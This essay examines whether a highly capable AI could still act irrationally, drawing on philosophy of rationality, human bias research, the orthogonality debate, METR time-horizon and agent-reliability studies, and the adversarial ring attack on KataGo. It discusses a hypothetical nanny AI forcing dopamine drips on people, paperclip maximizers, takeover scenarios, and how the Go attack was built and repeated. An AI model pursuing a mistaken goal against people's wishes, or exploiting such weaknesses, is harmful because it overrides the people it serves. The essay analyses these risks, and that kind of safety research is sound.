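Episodes of irrationality vary in frequency, in breadth (from one subject to all subjects), and in duration (from a momentary lapse to a delusion that lasts for years). Breadth and frequency largely determine whether a "dumb superintelligence" is a contradiction.

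| How often the system is irrational | On every subject | On one subject |
|---|---|---|
| Constantly or frequently | Contradictory, because it would fail at most long tasks | Consistent, if it still far outperforms people at nearly everything else |
| Rarely | Consistent, because its average performance hardly suffers | Consistent, and very hard to notice |

How often a system acts irrationally matters a great deal. If a task has 1,000 steps and any irrational step ruins it, a system that goes wrong on one step in a hundred will finish about one such task in 23,000, and nobody would call it a superintelligence. A system that goes wrong on one step in a million will finish 99.9% of them, but it will still act irrationally about 1,000 times in every billion steps. A system that can notice and repair its mistakes could make more of them and still succeed, so the exact numbers don't matter much,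 but there is a large gap between being rational enough to be extremely capable and never being irrational.

Loosemore was therefore right about a machine whose confusion is broad and constant. He could also object that a machine confused only about human happiness would still be confused about a broad subject. If it couldn't reason about what people want, it would be bad at persuading them, negotiating with them or predicting their actions, and so it couldn't outwit them.

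This is a good objection to the idea of a machine that is ignorant about happiness. But a machine might have a different narrow failure, in which it reasons well about human wishes when it predicts our behavior but doesn't use that knowledge when it evaluates its own plan. Whether any mind could work like that is partly a question for psychology, and humans have a roughly similar weakness.

### How much rationality a mind needs

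Davidson took seriously the suspicion that a mind can't be irrational at all without ceasing to be a mind. He borrowed an example from Freud, in which a man in a park trips over a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, the man worries that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, walks back and returns it to the path.

The man has a reason for everything he does. But Davidson asks us to suppose that the man himself thinks the danger isn't worth the time and trouble of going back, and that he goes back anyway. Philosophers call this *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Socrates denied that it ever happens, because he thought that people who act badly must be ignorant of what is best.

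Davidson thought that people do act against their own best judgment, and he tried to say exactly where the irrationality comes in. At first, the man's wish to move the branch is one consideration among several, and the others outweigh it. The same wish then makes him ignore his principle of doing what he judges best overall, without giving him any reason to think the principle wrong. Davidson found the same pattern in wishful thinking. A young man who wants shapely calves may come to believe that he has them because the belief is pleasant, but the pleasure is not evidence about his calves.

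One person's wish can cause another person's action without being that person's reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, you may come in to look at the flower and never learn of my wish. Davidson suggested that something similar can happen within a single mind if it contains several partly independent structures of beliefs and desires. Each structure must be more consistent than the mind as a whole.

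Davidson also thought there was a limit to how irrational someone could be. We work out what people believe by finding an interpretation that makes overall sense of what they say and do. We can't credit someone with the thought that a piece of ice is melting unless they also have many true beliefs about ice, water and cold. We can identify a few inconsistencies against a largely sensible background, but as they become more common, we gradually lose our grounds for saying that the person believes anything in particular.

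A completely incoherent machine therefore couldn't be Loosemore's "dumb superintelligence" either. Unless most of its other beliefs made sense, we couldn't say that it sincerely believes its drips will make people happy. But this argument is about interpretation, and you might reply that a machine could have beliefs that nobody can interpret.

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) reached a similar conclusion by considering how we use people's beliefs to predict their actions. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and watches where she runs. The trick works because she draws the obvious conclusion from what she believes and acts on it. If people drew no conclusions from their beliefs, we couldn't use those beliefs to predict what they would do.

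Cherniak therefore rejected theories that require no rationality of a believer. He also rejected theories that require a believer to do everything that would seem to serve its desires, since no human being has ever done that. His intermediate condition is that a creature with beliefs and desires would attempt "some, but not necessarily all" of the actions that seem appropriate in light of them. It must also avoid attempting too many inappropriate actions, because otherwise a creature that moved at random would eventually qualify as having any given set of beliefs.

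Cherniak admitted that this condition is vague. He thought psychology could make it more precise for a given kind of creature by finding out which inferences that creature finds easy and how its memory works. He left open whether there are particular inferences that every believer must be able to make. Evnine (2001) argued against him that certain logical abilities are universal. But even if every thinker can infer "the dam will break" from "if it rains, the dam will break" and "it is raining", it doesn't follow that every thinker does so whenever it matters.

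A superintelligence could not be perfectly rational either. If it checked whether 300 independent statements were consistent by trying every combination of true and false, it would face 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Quicker methods often exist, but no known method is quick in every case. Cherniak thought that these limits would apply even to a creature that could use the resources of the whole galaxy and compute until the heat death of the universe.

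Trying to reason perfectly would also be a mistake, because almost all the valid inferences a thinker could make at any moment are useless. A rational thinker ignores most of them, since working through them while a nearby dam was breaking would leave no time to escape.

These limits don't excuse the nanny with its drips, because seeing what is wrong with its plan takes little computation. Cherniak's remarks about memory are more relevant to that case. People often use different beliefs in different situations, and a contradiction can survive for years because they never think of both sides at once. In Cherniak's example, a tenant knows that his trumpet annoys his landlord. If he remembers this while he is practising, he will almost certainly expect a complaint. If it doesn't come to mind, he may keep playing without worrying. A mind that knows more has more beliefs to compare. A million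 beliefs make about 500 billion pairs, and some contradictions only appear when you combine three or more.

Cherniak complained that Davidson seemed to demand perfect consistency in his earlier work, for example when he doubted that anyone could really prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. But Davidson's 1982 essay plainly allows for inconsistent minds. Both philosophers argue that having beliefs at all requires a minimum of rationality. A superintelligence would have to be well above that minimum, but their arguments don't show how often a mind above it will be irrational.

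### Clever people and their biases

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued for decades that intelligence and rationality are different and that intelligence tests mostly fail to measure rationality. He coined the word "dysrationalia" for the failure to think rationally despite adequate intelligence. People taking an intelligence test are told that there is a problem to solve and that they should try their best, whereas in ordinary life they have to notice the problem themselves and may have to doubt an answer they like.

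One example is the *bias blind spot*, people's general tendency to think that others are more prone to bias than they are. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) looked for this in two studies covering many classic errors in human judgment, and compared the size of each person's blind spot with measures of cognitive ability. More able people did not have smaller blind spots and, if anything, had larger ones. People without a blind spot were also no better at avoiding the errors.

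In the two experiments of *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, children as young as seven rated others as more likely than themselves to behave in biased ways, but saw little or no difference for neutral behaviors. The researchers suspect that this blind spot has the same cause in children and adults, the "introspection illusion", in which people search their own minds for bias, find none because bias often works unconsciously, and conclude that they are unbiased.

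Training in careful thinking doesn't seem to remove the tendency to see less bias in oneself than in others. *Biases in ecological research* reports a survey in which scientists rated the risk of bias in their own studies as much lower than in other people's studies in the same field. The gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. This is only indirect evidence, because seniority isn't intelligence and senior scientists may have learned to avoid some biases. But it does show that experts who know what bias is can still see it mainly in their colleagues' work.

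This is the kind of narrow failure I described for the machine. People have the knowledge and apply it competently to others, but not to themselves. An AI might not have the human version of the problem, since its developers could give it better access to its own workings than introspection gives us. They would have to check that the access was accurate.

A related failure is *myside bias*, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favor of what you already think. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* describes an experiment in which Macpherson and Stanovich counted the arguments people produced for and against their own opinions. The balance between the two was unrelated to how open-minded people were or how much they enjoyed thinking. Other studies found almost no correlation between open-mindedness and biased evaluation of information. However, these findings concern thinking style and don't show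 how myside bias relates to raw intelligence.

Delusions offer more extreme cases. People with Capgras delusion believe that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a husband or wife. A common explanation is that brain damage or illness has weakened the feeling of familiarity that a loved one's face normally produces, and that something else stops the patient from rejecting the idea of an impostor. Many patients never look for the missing person, which suggests that the belief isn't connected to the rest of their thinking in the usual way. Some have dementia or schizophrenia and have much wider problems. Others reason normally about most other things, which shows that a mind can be badly and persistently wrong about one subject without a general failure of reasoning.

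### Whether greater ability would cure this

Loosemore's defenders can reply that none of these people was a superintelligence, and that the differences in ability between humans may be tiny compared with the difference between us and such a machine. Some errors also become less common as ability increases.

*Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* provides good evidence that people with higher "cognitive sophistication", a score combining several measures, tend to hold fewer false beliefs about the disease. The correlations between the score and the number of false beliefs were −0.34 in Canada, −0.40 in the United Kingdom and −0.46 in the United States. In the last two countries, sophistication predicted false beliefs better than political ideology did.

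*Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* distinguishes between people's skill at telling conspiracy claims apart and their general tendency to accept or reject all of them. People with more of this skill tended to have more general knowledge, better scientific reasoning and higher scores for cognitive reflection, the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer. Once the researchers accounted for this skill, the general tendency predicted little or nothing.

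These effects are substantial but leave plenty of room for exceptions. If both scores follow a bell curve, the American correlation of −0.46 implies that about one in seven people whose sophistication is two standard deviations above average (roughly the top 2%) would still have more false beliefs than the average person. The same study found that sophistication didn't strongly or consistently predict how people saw the risk of the disease or whether they intended to change their behavior.

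These trends can't safely be extended far beyond the human range. If an error becomes steadily rarer as ability rises, a superintelligence might almost never make it. If an error is unrelated to ability among humans, it may or may not stay unrelated at much higher levels. A superintelligence could also have safeguards that humans lack, such as having a thousand copies of itself check a plan, although the copies might all share the same blind spot. The human evidence doesn't establish how rational a superintelligence would be, but it undermines the assumption that every kind of rationality comes automatically with intelligence, and Loosemore's argument needs something like that assumption.

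### An argument about the word "intelligence"

Some philosophers think the whole case for catastrophic risk from AI depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the *orthogonality thesis*, Nick Bostrom's name for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

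Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think they are about different kinds of intelligence. They argue that an AI would need a greater degree of human-like general intelligence to escape our control, and that this includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that winning isn't the point, or may stop playing if something more important comes up. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

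Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who has to find ways of carrying out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess AI that could only reason like the foot soldier would consider nothing but chess moves. If it can work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, or that it can't win once somebody has switched it off, it can reason about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also have the thought that some things matter more than winning.

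The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to them a few months later in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, and finds it hard to think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. A superintelligent paperclip maker would be able to reflect on its goal, and sometimes it might. But like Bensinger's genie, it would judge any new goal by the one it already has, so it would usually stay with paperclips.

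In exceptional cases, an AI can serve its current goal by agreeing to replace it. Häggström imagines a paperclip-making AI that meets a stronger AI. The stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers 10^17 paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker agrees because that way there will be more paperclips.

He also thinks that Müller and Cannon are unclear about which thoughts the machine can have. It can consider the idea that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, but it won't accept the idea if "better" means "leads to more victories at Go". A more intelligent agent is also less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, and nobody counts that as a limitation.

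Häggström concedes that most of this would fail if there were an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would feel compelled to follow. He doubts that one exists, and notes that it might not save us anyway, since it might call for turning all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure, and human brains are unlikely to be the best design for that.

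Häggström seems to have the better case on the original question of whether the argument is valid. The ability to think about a goal doesn't supply a reason to change it. Davidson had noticed something similar about people who set out to reform their own desires. The desire they want to change gives them no reason to change it, so the reason has to come from another value they hold. Humans have many values that can supply such a reason, but a machine with a single goal would have no other value to draw on.

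Neither side says much about irrational episodes, though, and Häggström's argument partly rules them out by definition. Müller and Cannon consider an AI that sees that its goal is wrong and pursues it anyway, which they connect with weakness of will. Häggström rules out a machine that revises its goal without acting on the new one, because a system's goal is, by definition, whatever it acts toward. If you apply this definition to every action, no system can act against its goals, and the man with the branch must really have wanted above all to go back to the park. This is Socrates' view again. It makes more sense to infer a system's goal from its behavior over a long period, which allows for the occasional action that doesn't fit.

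Häggström says that the drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin is among the closest human approximations to a paperclip maker's wholehearted dedication. But many addicts would say that they are acting against their own judgment. Someone watching the robbery couldn't tell whether the addict was perfectly dedicated to a bad goal or failing to act on a good one.

Müller and Cannon's argument gives Loosemore some support, because a machine that often steps back from its tasks has more chances to notice its own mistakes. But their evidence is only that humans sometimes reflect on their goals and revise them. A mind that reflects only sometimes will catch some of its irrational episodes and miss others.

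### What a high average hides

Both papers quote a definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from more than 70 others in 2007: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter also turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments get much more weight than complicated ones. The result is a weighted total, similar to an average over all the situations the agent might face.

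An agent can score very highly and still sometimes fail disastrously. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of 2^−100, which is less than 10^−30, so an agent could fail completely there and its score would barely change. Within any one environment, V is an average over chance outcomes, so an agent that does extremely well 99.999% of the time and fails disastrously the rest of the time will also score almost perfectly.

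The scale also understates catastrophic failures, because no score can be below 0. Suppose two systems each face a million equally important situations. The cautious one earns 0.9 every time. The brilliant one earns 1 in all but ten situations, where it causes a catastrophe and earns 0. The brilliant system's average is 0.99999, so by this measure it is clearly more intelligent. If we instead score each catastrophe as −1,000,000, its average falls to about −9, and anyone would prefer the cautious system.

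Legg and Hutter were trying to measure intelligence, and an average is a reasonable way to do that. If the definition of intelligence also required a system to avoid rare catastrophes, Loosemore would be right by definition that no superintelligence is dumb. But good results on ordinary tasks would then not be enough to show that a system was a superintelligence, and you would still have to worry about very capable systems that didn't meet the definition.

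### Whether a malfunctioning mind is a harmless one

We might still hope that an irrational machine would be too muddled to do much damage. Taking over the world presumably requires a long and complicated plan, and by the earlier arithmetic, frequent mistakes quickly ruin such plans. We probably don't need to fear the ten-year strategy of a system that gets one step in a hundred wrong.

Many arguments that AI poses a catastrophic risk assume something close to a perfect utility maximizer, which has a reason to seize anything that might help it. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that no physical system can be one, because the computation is intractable. Real systems are at best "pseudo-agents", which push toward some outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. For example, a machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in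 the hallway, move north", could reliably tidy a house without ever trying to acquire a mining empire to do it better.

Such a machine needn't become more coherent over time. Grace imagines a creature that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that something is wrong with oranges and decides to value them as much as pears. It still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so it is as inconsistent as before. Grace suspects that most attempts at repair would go better but doesn't claim to know.

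If Grace is right, a future full of imperfectly coherent AI systems is less likely to contain one that sets out to conquer the universe. That is reassuring, but Grace also pictures these systems trading shares, directing traffic and running companies. People can give an incoherent system control of something important because it is useful most of the time, and it can then do harm without planning to.

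A single bad command can cause serious harm. In 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The software had little intelligence and no strategy, but it had access to the market, it acted quickly, and nobody stopped it in time. A superintelligence put in charge of a power grid because of its long record of excellent decisions could likewise cause serious harm during a brief irrational episode.

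The expected harm is roughly the number of decisions, times the chance of a lapse in each, times the chance that nothing stops it, times the damage it does. A system that makes ten million important decisions a year and has a lapse in one out of ten million will have about one lapse a year. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on the last two factors, which people can control to some extent by limiting what the system may do alone, building in delays before irreversible actions, and using Loosemore's sanity checks. A one-second lapse is fairly easy to contain this way, because the system will probably agree that it made a mistake when somebody asks about it a minute later.

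A brief lapse also can't produce the nanny in Loosemore's story. Putting billions of people on dopamine drips would take months of work and great skill in handling people who object. The machine would have to be irrational about one thing for a long time while staying competent at everything else, rather like the patients whose delusion concerns only a husband or wife.

Davidson's account of the divided mind suggests that a system can be highly capable and still act irrationally. On his view, the part of the mind that drives an irrational action has its own orderly beliefs and desires and can pursue its ends intelligently. A machine with such a part could use all its other abilities to act on one fixed mistake, and might plan very well in doing so.

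## How capability and reliability come apart in AI systems

Researchers can easily test an AI system on the same problem a hundred times without it remembering earlier attempts, which is impossible with a human expert. This lets them measure how erratically the system fails as well as how much it can do. No existing system is a superintelligence, but some can do work that takes skilled people many hours, and researchers can compare models released over several years.

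A failure counts as irrational only if the system could have seen its mistake, and repeated runs also help to check this. If a system fails a task every time, it probably lacks the ability, so the failure is incompetence rather than irrationality. If it fails only sometimes, it may have had the ability and not used it, or its successes may have been lucky guesses.

### Time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit, compares AI agents with people by the length of the tasks they can do. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve estimating the agent's chance of success at each task length. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which that chance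 is 50% and 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these times measure how hard a task is for people. The agent usually works several times faster.

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time-horizon method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete 50% of the time, so even models that sometimes succeeded at difficult tasks couldn't reliably do moderately long ones.

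Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had an especially large gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had published. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

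To judge whether that gap is surprising, we need some idea of how quickly success should fall as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of fatally going wrong in every minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon *h* as its half-life:

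P(success on a task of length *t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

*t* = *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × *h*

For Opus 4.5, *h* is 289 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR estimated it at 27 minutes, less than a third of that. The formula also predicts that Opus 4.5 would fail about 6% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's estimate is 20%. So Opus 4.5 was less reliable on fairly short tasks than its success on long ones would suggest.

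The table makes the same comparison for other Anthropic models. METR measured the first two on its original suite and the last two on a larger one.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under constant risk | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |
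| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | about 4 h |

The figures for Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, from February 2026. METR corrected a mistake in its method the next month, and the 50% horizon fell to about 12 hours.

All four models had shorter 80% horizons than a constant risk of failure predicts, though Ord considered the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the margin of error. But the 80% horizons rose from 15 minutes to about four hours in little more than a year. Kwa and colleagues had found that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, about every seven months. Later models were generally more reliable on tasks of any given length, but each model still failed fairly often at work much easier than the hardest work it could sometimes do.

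Requiring much higher reliability would make the horizons far shorter. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, which would be about four minutes for Opus 4.5. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

### Whether agents recover from their mistakes

Ord thought that a constant risk of failure during a task would suggest that agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Long tasks have many steps, and if an agent can't recover, failing at any one of them would ruin the whole attempt. This bears on Loosemore's argument because he expected an intelligent machine to notice when its plan was going wrong and reconsider.

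Human success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. In Kwa and colleagues' data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. They may have been better at repairing their mistakes, or the group may have mixed stronger and weaker people, which would also make the success rate fall more slowly.

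In January 2026, the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a curve with an extra parameter, *k*, that lets the risk of failure rise or fall during a task. The risk is constant when *k* is 1 and declines when *k* is lower. He found values below 1 for every model. The models had values of around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Hamilton compared long-running agents to whales and elephants, which have far more cells than we do and should get far more cancer, but have probably evolved better ways of correcting errors. His results persuaded Ord, who dropped his assumption of a constant rate and explained why in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

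This explains part of the gap for Opus 4.5. With *k* at 0.6, its 80% horizon should be about 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 minutes but still too long. Ord had expected the model to have a more human-like *k* and was "pretty puzzled" that it didn't, though he noted that the data for any single model are noisy.

But a declining curve doesn't show that agents become steadier as they work. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the risk of failure stays constant within each task. The agent will succeed at about 47% of two-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, its success rate would fall from 47% to 22%. At four hours, the agent fails almost all the hard tasks but still completes most of the easy ones, which keeps its average up.

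Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves can't distinguish this from risk that really declines, however precisely anyone measures them. Repeated runs of the same task can help tell them apart. If the risk is constant within each task, and an agent's runs are independent, succeeding twice in a row at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the risk declines, two successes at a one-hour task should be as likely as one success at a task longer than two hours.

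Zhao found no good evidence in METR's data that the risk of failure declines during a task. For the five strongest models in the original release, succeeding at two one-hour tasks was typically about as likely as succeeding at one task of roughly 80 minutes. That suggests the risk rises during a task, as it would if small mistakes accumulated. But the result depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, and in the newer release it disappears for the strongest models when Zhao uses only tasks that people were actually timed on. Another possible explanation is that the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time people need to complete them. Zhao suggests testing agents on shortened versions of the same task to separate these explanations.

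### How much the horizons can tell us

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because the strongest models solve too many of the hardest ones. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Changing the tasks also changes the results. When METR (2026) moved to its larger suite in January, its estimate rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and by 55% for GPT-5.

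Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises again. A slightly higher or lower success rate could therefore greatly change an 80% horizon that falls between two and 30 minutes, so the exact figure of 27 minutes means little.

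METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton compared two curves that fit the existing data about equally well, and Ord points out that one gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the other. Gary Marcus complains that a 50% success rate is no evidence of reliable performance. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that AI systems still have plenty of room to improve on the tests if the required success rate is 80% or 95%.

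Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI began publishing detailed records of its agents' success at the company's own research work, and Google followed with a similar chart. In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam used both charts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and found that agents succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Experts who know a project well may need as little as a tenth of the time that METR's contractors do, which would explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

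These numbers don't directly measure how often models act irrationally, because failures can have other causes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed are probably beyond its ability, or perhaps broken. Only the failures on tasks with mixed results give us much reason to suspect that the model could have done better, and some of those may just reflect difficult problems on which it needed luck.

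### Testing for reliability

Researchers at Princeton tried to measure reliability separately from success. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four questions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Does the system behave the same way when you run it again?
- Does it still work when something small changes?
- Can it tell when it is likely to fail?
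- How much harm does it do when it fails?

Rabanser and colleagues divided these into twelve measures and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve things like web browsing and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for airline customers. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used the other 26.

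Each agent attempted every task five times. If it succeeded in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task was (2*p* − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it succeeds all five times or fails all five times, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, renamed fields in databases and made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time.

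Across models released over 24 months, success rates rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA. Models became better at estimating their chance of success across many tasks, but on GAIA they didn't get noticeably better at identifying which tasks they had failed, and some of the latest models got worse. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a problem in more ways.

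Part of this follows from the consistency formula. An agent that used to solve a task one time in five and now solves it half the time has become more capable, but its consistency has fallen from 0.36 to 0. If it improves until it succeeds every time, its consistency will rise to 1. Some of the lack of progress in consistency may therefore come from models moving from steady failure to occasional success. That would support the view that models will become reliable once they are capable enough, but they may not reach steady success on every kind of task.

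The rewording test is harder to explain away. Many models did worse when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", although the newest models did modestly better. These models can recognise that the two sentences mean the same thing, so an agent that handles one request and fails at the other has the relevant ability but doesn't use it. That is fairly close to an irrational episode. The same models coped well with broken tools, which might have seemed more likely to cause trouble.

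Other failures in the study are less relevant to Loosemore's question. On τ-bench, agents most often broke the rules by charging or refunding the wrong amount, and much of that may be bad arithmetic. An agent that skips an identity check its instructions require is more relevant. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues left harm out of the overall score so that a good average wouldn't hide a rare catastrophe.

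The paper acknowledges that its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that each was tested with just one setup, and that another language model judged the violations. Five attempts per task are also too few to reveal most rare failures. The study therefore provides good evidence that reliability can lag behind success, but much weaker evidence about how far it will lag in more capable systems.

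### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a very capable system fails, it might fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by doing something that serves no purpose at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate these possibilities by splitting a model's errors into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same when you run the model again, and *variance* is the part that changes from run to run. For squared errors,

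average error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, and all of it is bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

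In one study, failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, across every task and leading model measured. Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments and less in others. The study concluded that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate this incoherence.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a more capable model can have a higher error-incoherence while behaving less erratically. A small model might have a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1, which gives an error of 10 and an incoherence of 10%. A larger model might have a squared bias and a variance of 0.5 each. Its incoherence would be 50%, even though its total error is a tenth as large and its variance is half as large.

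Problem difficulty might also explain the link between long reasoning and incoherence. Models tend to reason longer about harder problems, and they may give scattered answers to those problems because they are guessing. Unless the difficulty stays the same, it's hard to tell whether the extra reasoning causes the incoherence. A person who has no idea how many people live in Paraguay will also give different answers on different days, which isn't irrational.

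Low variance wouldn't show that a system is rational either. A machine with a fixed delusion makes the same mistake every time, so all of its error would count as bias. The same would be true of a machine that competently pursues a wrong goal. A nanny AI that chose dopamine drips in every run would have an error-incoherence of zero. The measure is useful for finding erratic behavior, but to find irrational behavior you also need to know what the system was able to work out.

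### The Go program and the ring

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned largely by playing against itself, is much stronger than any human.

In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It found a simple strategy, which is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups and then gradually surround the ring from outside. KataGo fails to protect the ring until it is too late, and loses a huge number of stones at once. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and it did so by exploiting this weakness rather than by playing Go well.

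Giving KataGo more time to search didn't solve the problem. The program chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, and the amount it explores is measured in "visits". The attacker could still beat KataGo when it used ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and convincingly beat several superhuman Go programs without help from a computer.

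KataGo's developers then trained it on examples of the attack. It learned to counter the original version, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new variants still worked. After further training, the attackers won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which used 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from that attack and another to its training. The researchers then trained a new attacker, which formed bigger, more oblong rings. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

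The attackers' win rates of 65% and 56% were well below the original 97%, so the training helped KataGo. The researchers thought it had made attacks harder to find and perhaps reduced their range. They also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network, but newly trained attackers beat those programs as well. A human could easily answer all of the ring attacks correctly. These results date from 2024, and KataGo may have improved since, but two rounds of repair had failed to remove a known weakness.

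KataGo misjudges the position, and even a very long search doesn't correct the error. It doesn't appear to detect the danger to its ring and then ignore it, so by the definition used here, the failure is probably incompetence rather than irrationality. The incompetence is very narrow, because the program evaluates almost every other position better than people do.

Loosemore could reasonably object that KataGo's losses aren't evidence about the machine he describes, which has a huge amount of other knowledge that might help it notice a mistake. A Go program isn't generally intelligent. It processes only the board, so it can't hear the audience react, read an article about the attack or investigate why it keeps losing to amateurs. A human professional who lost this way would probably not do so twice.

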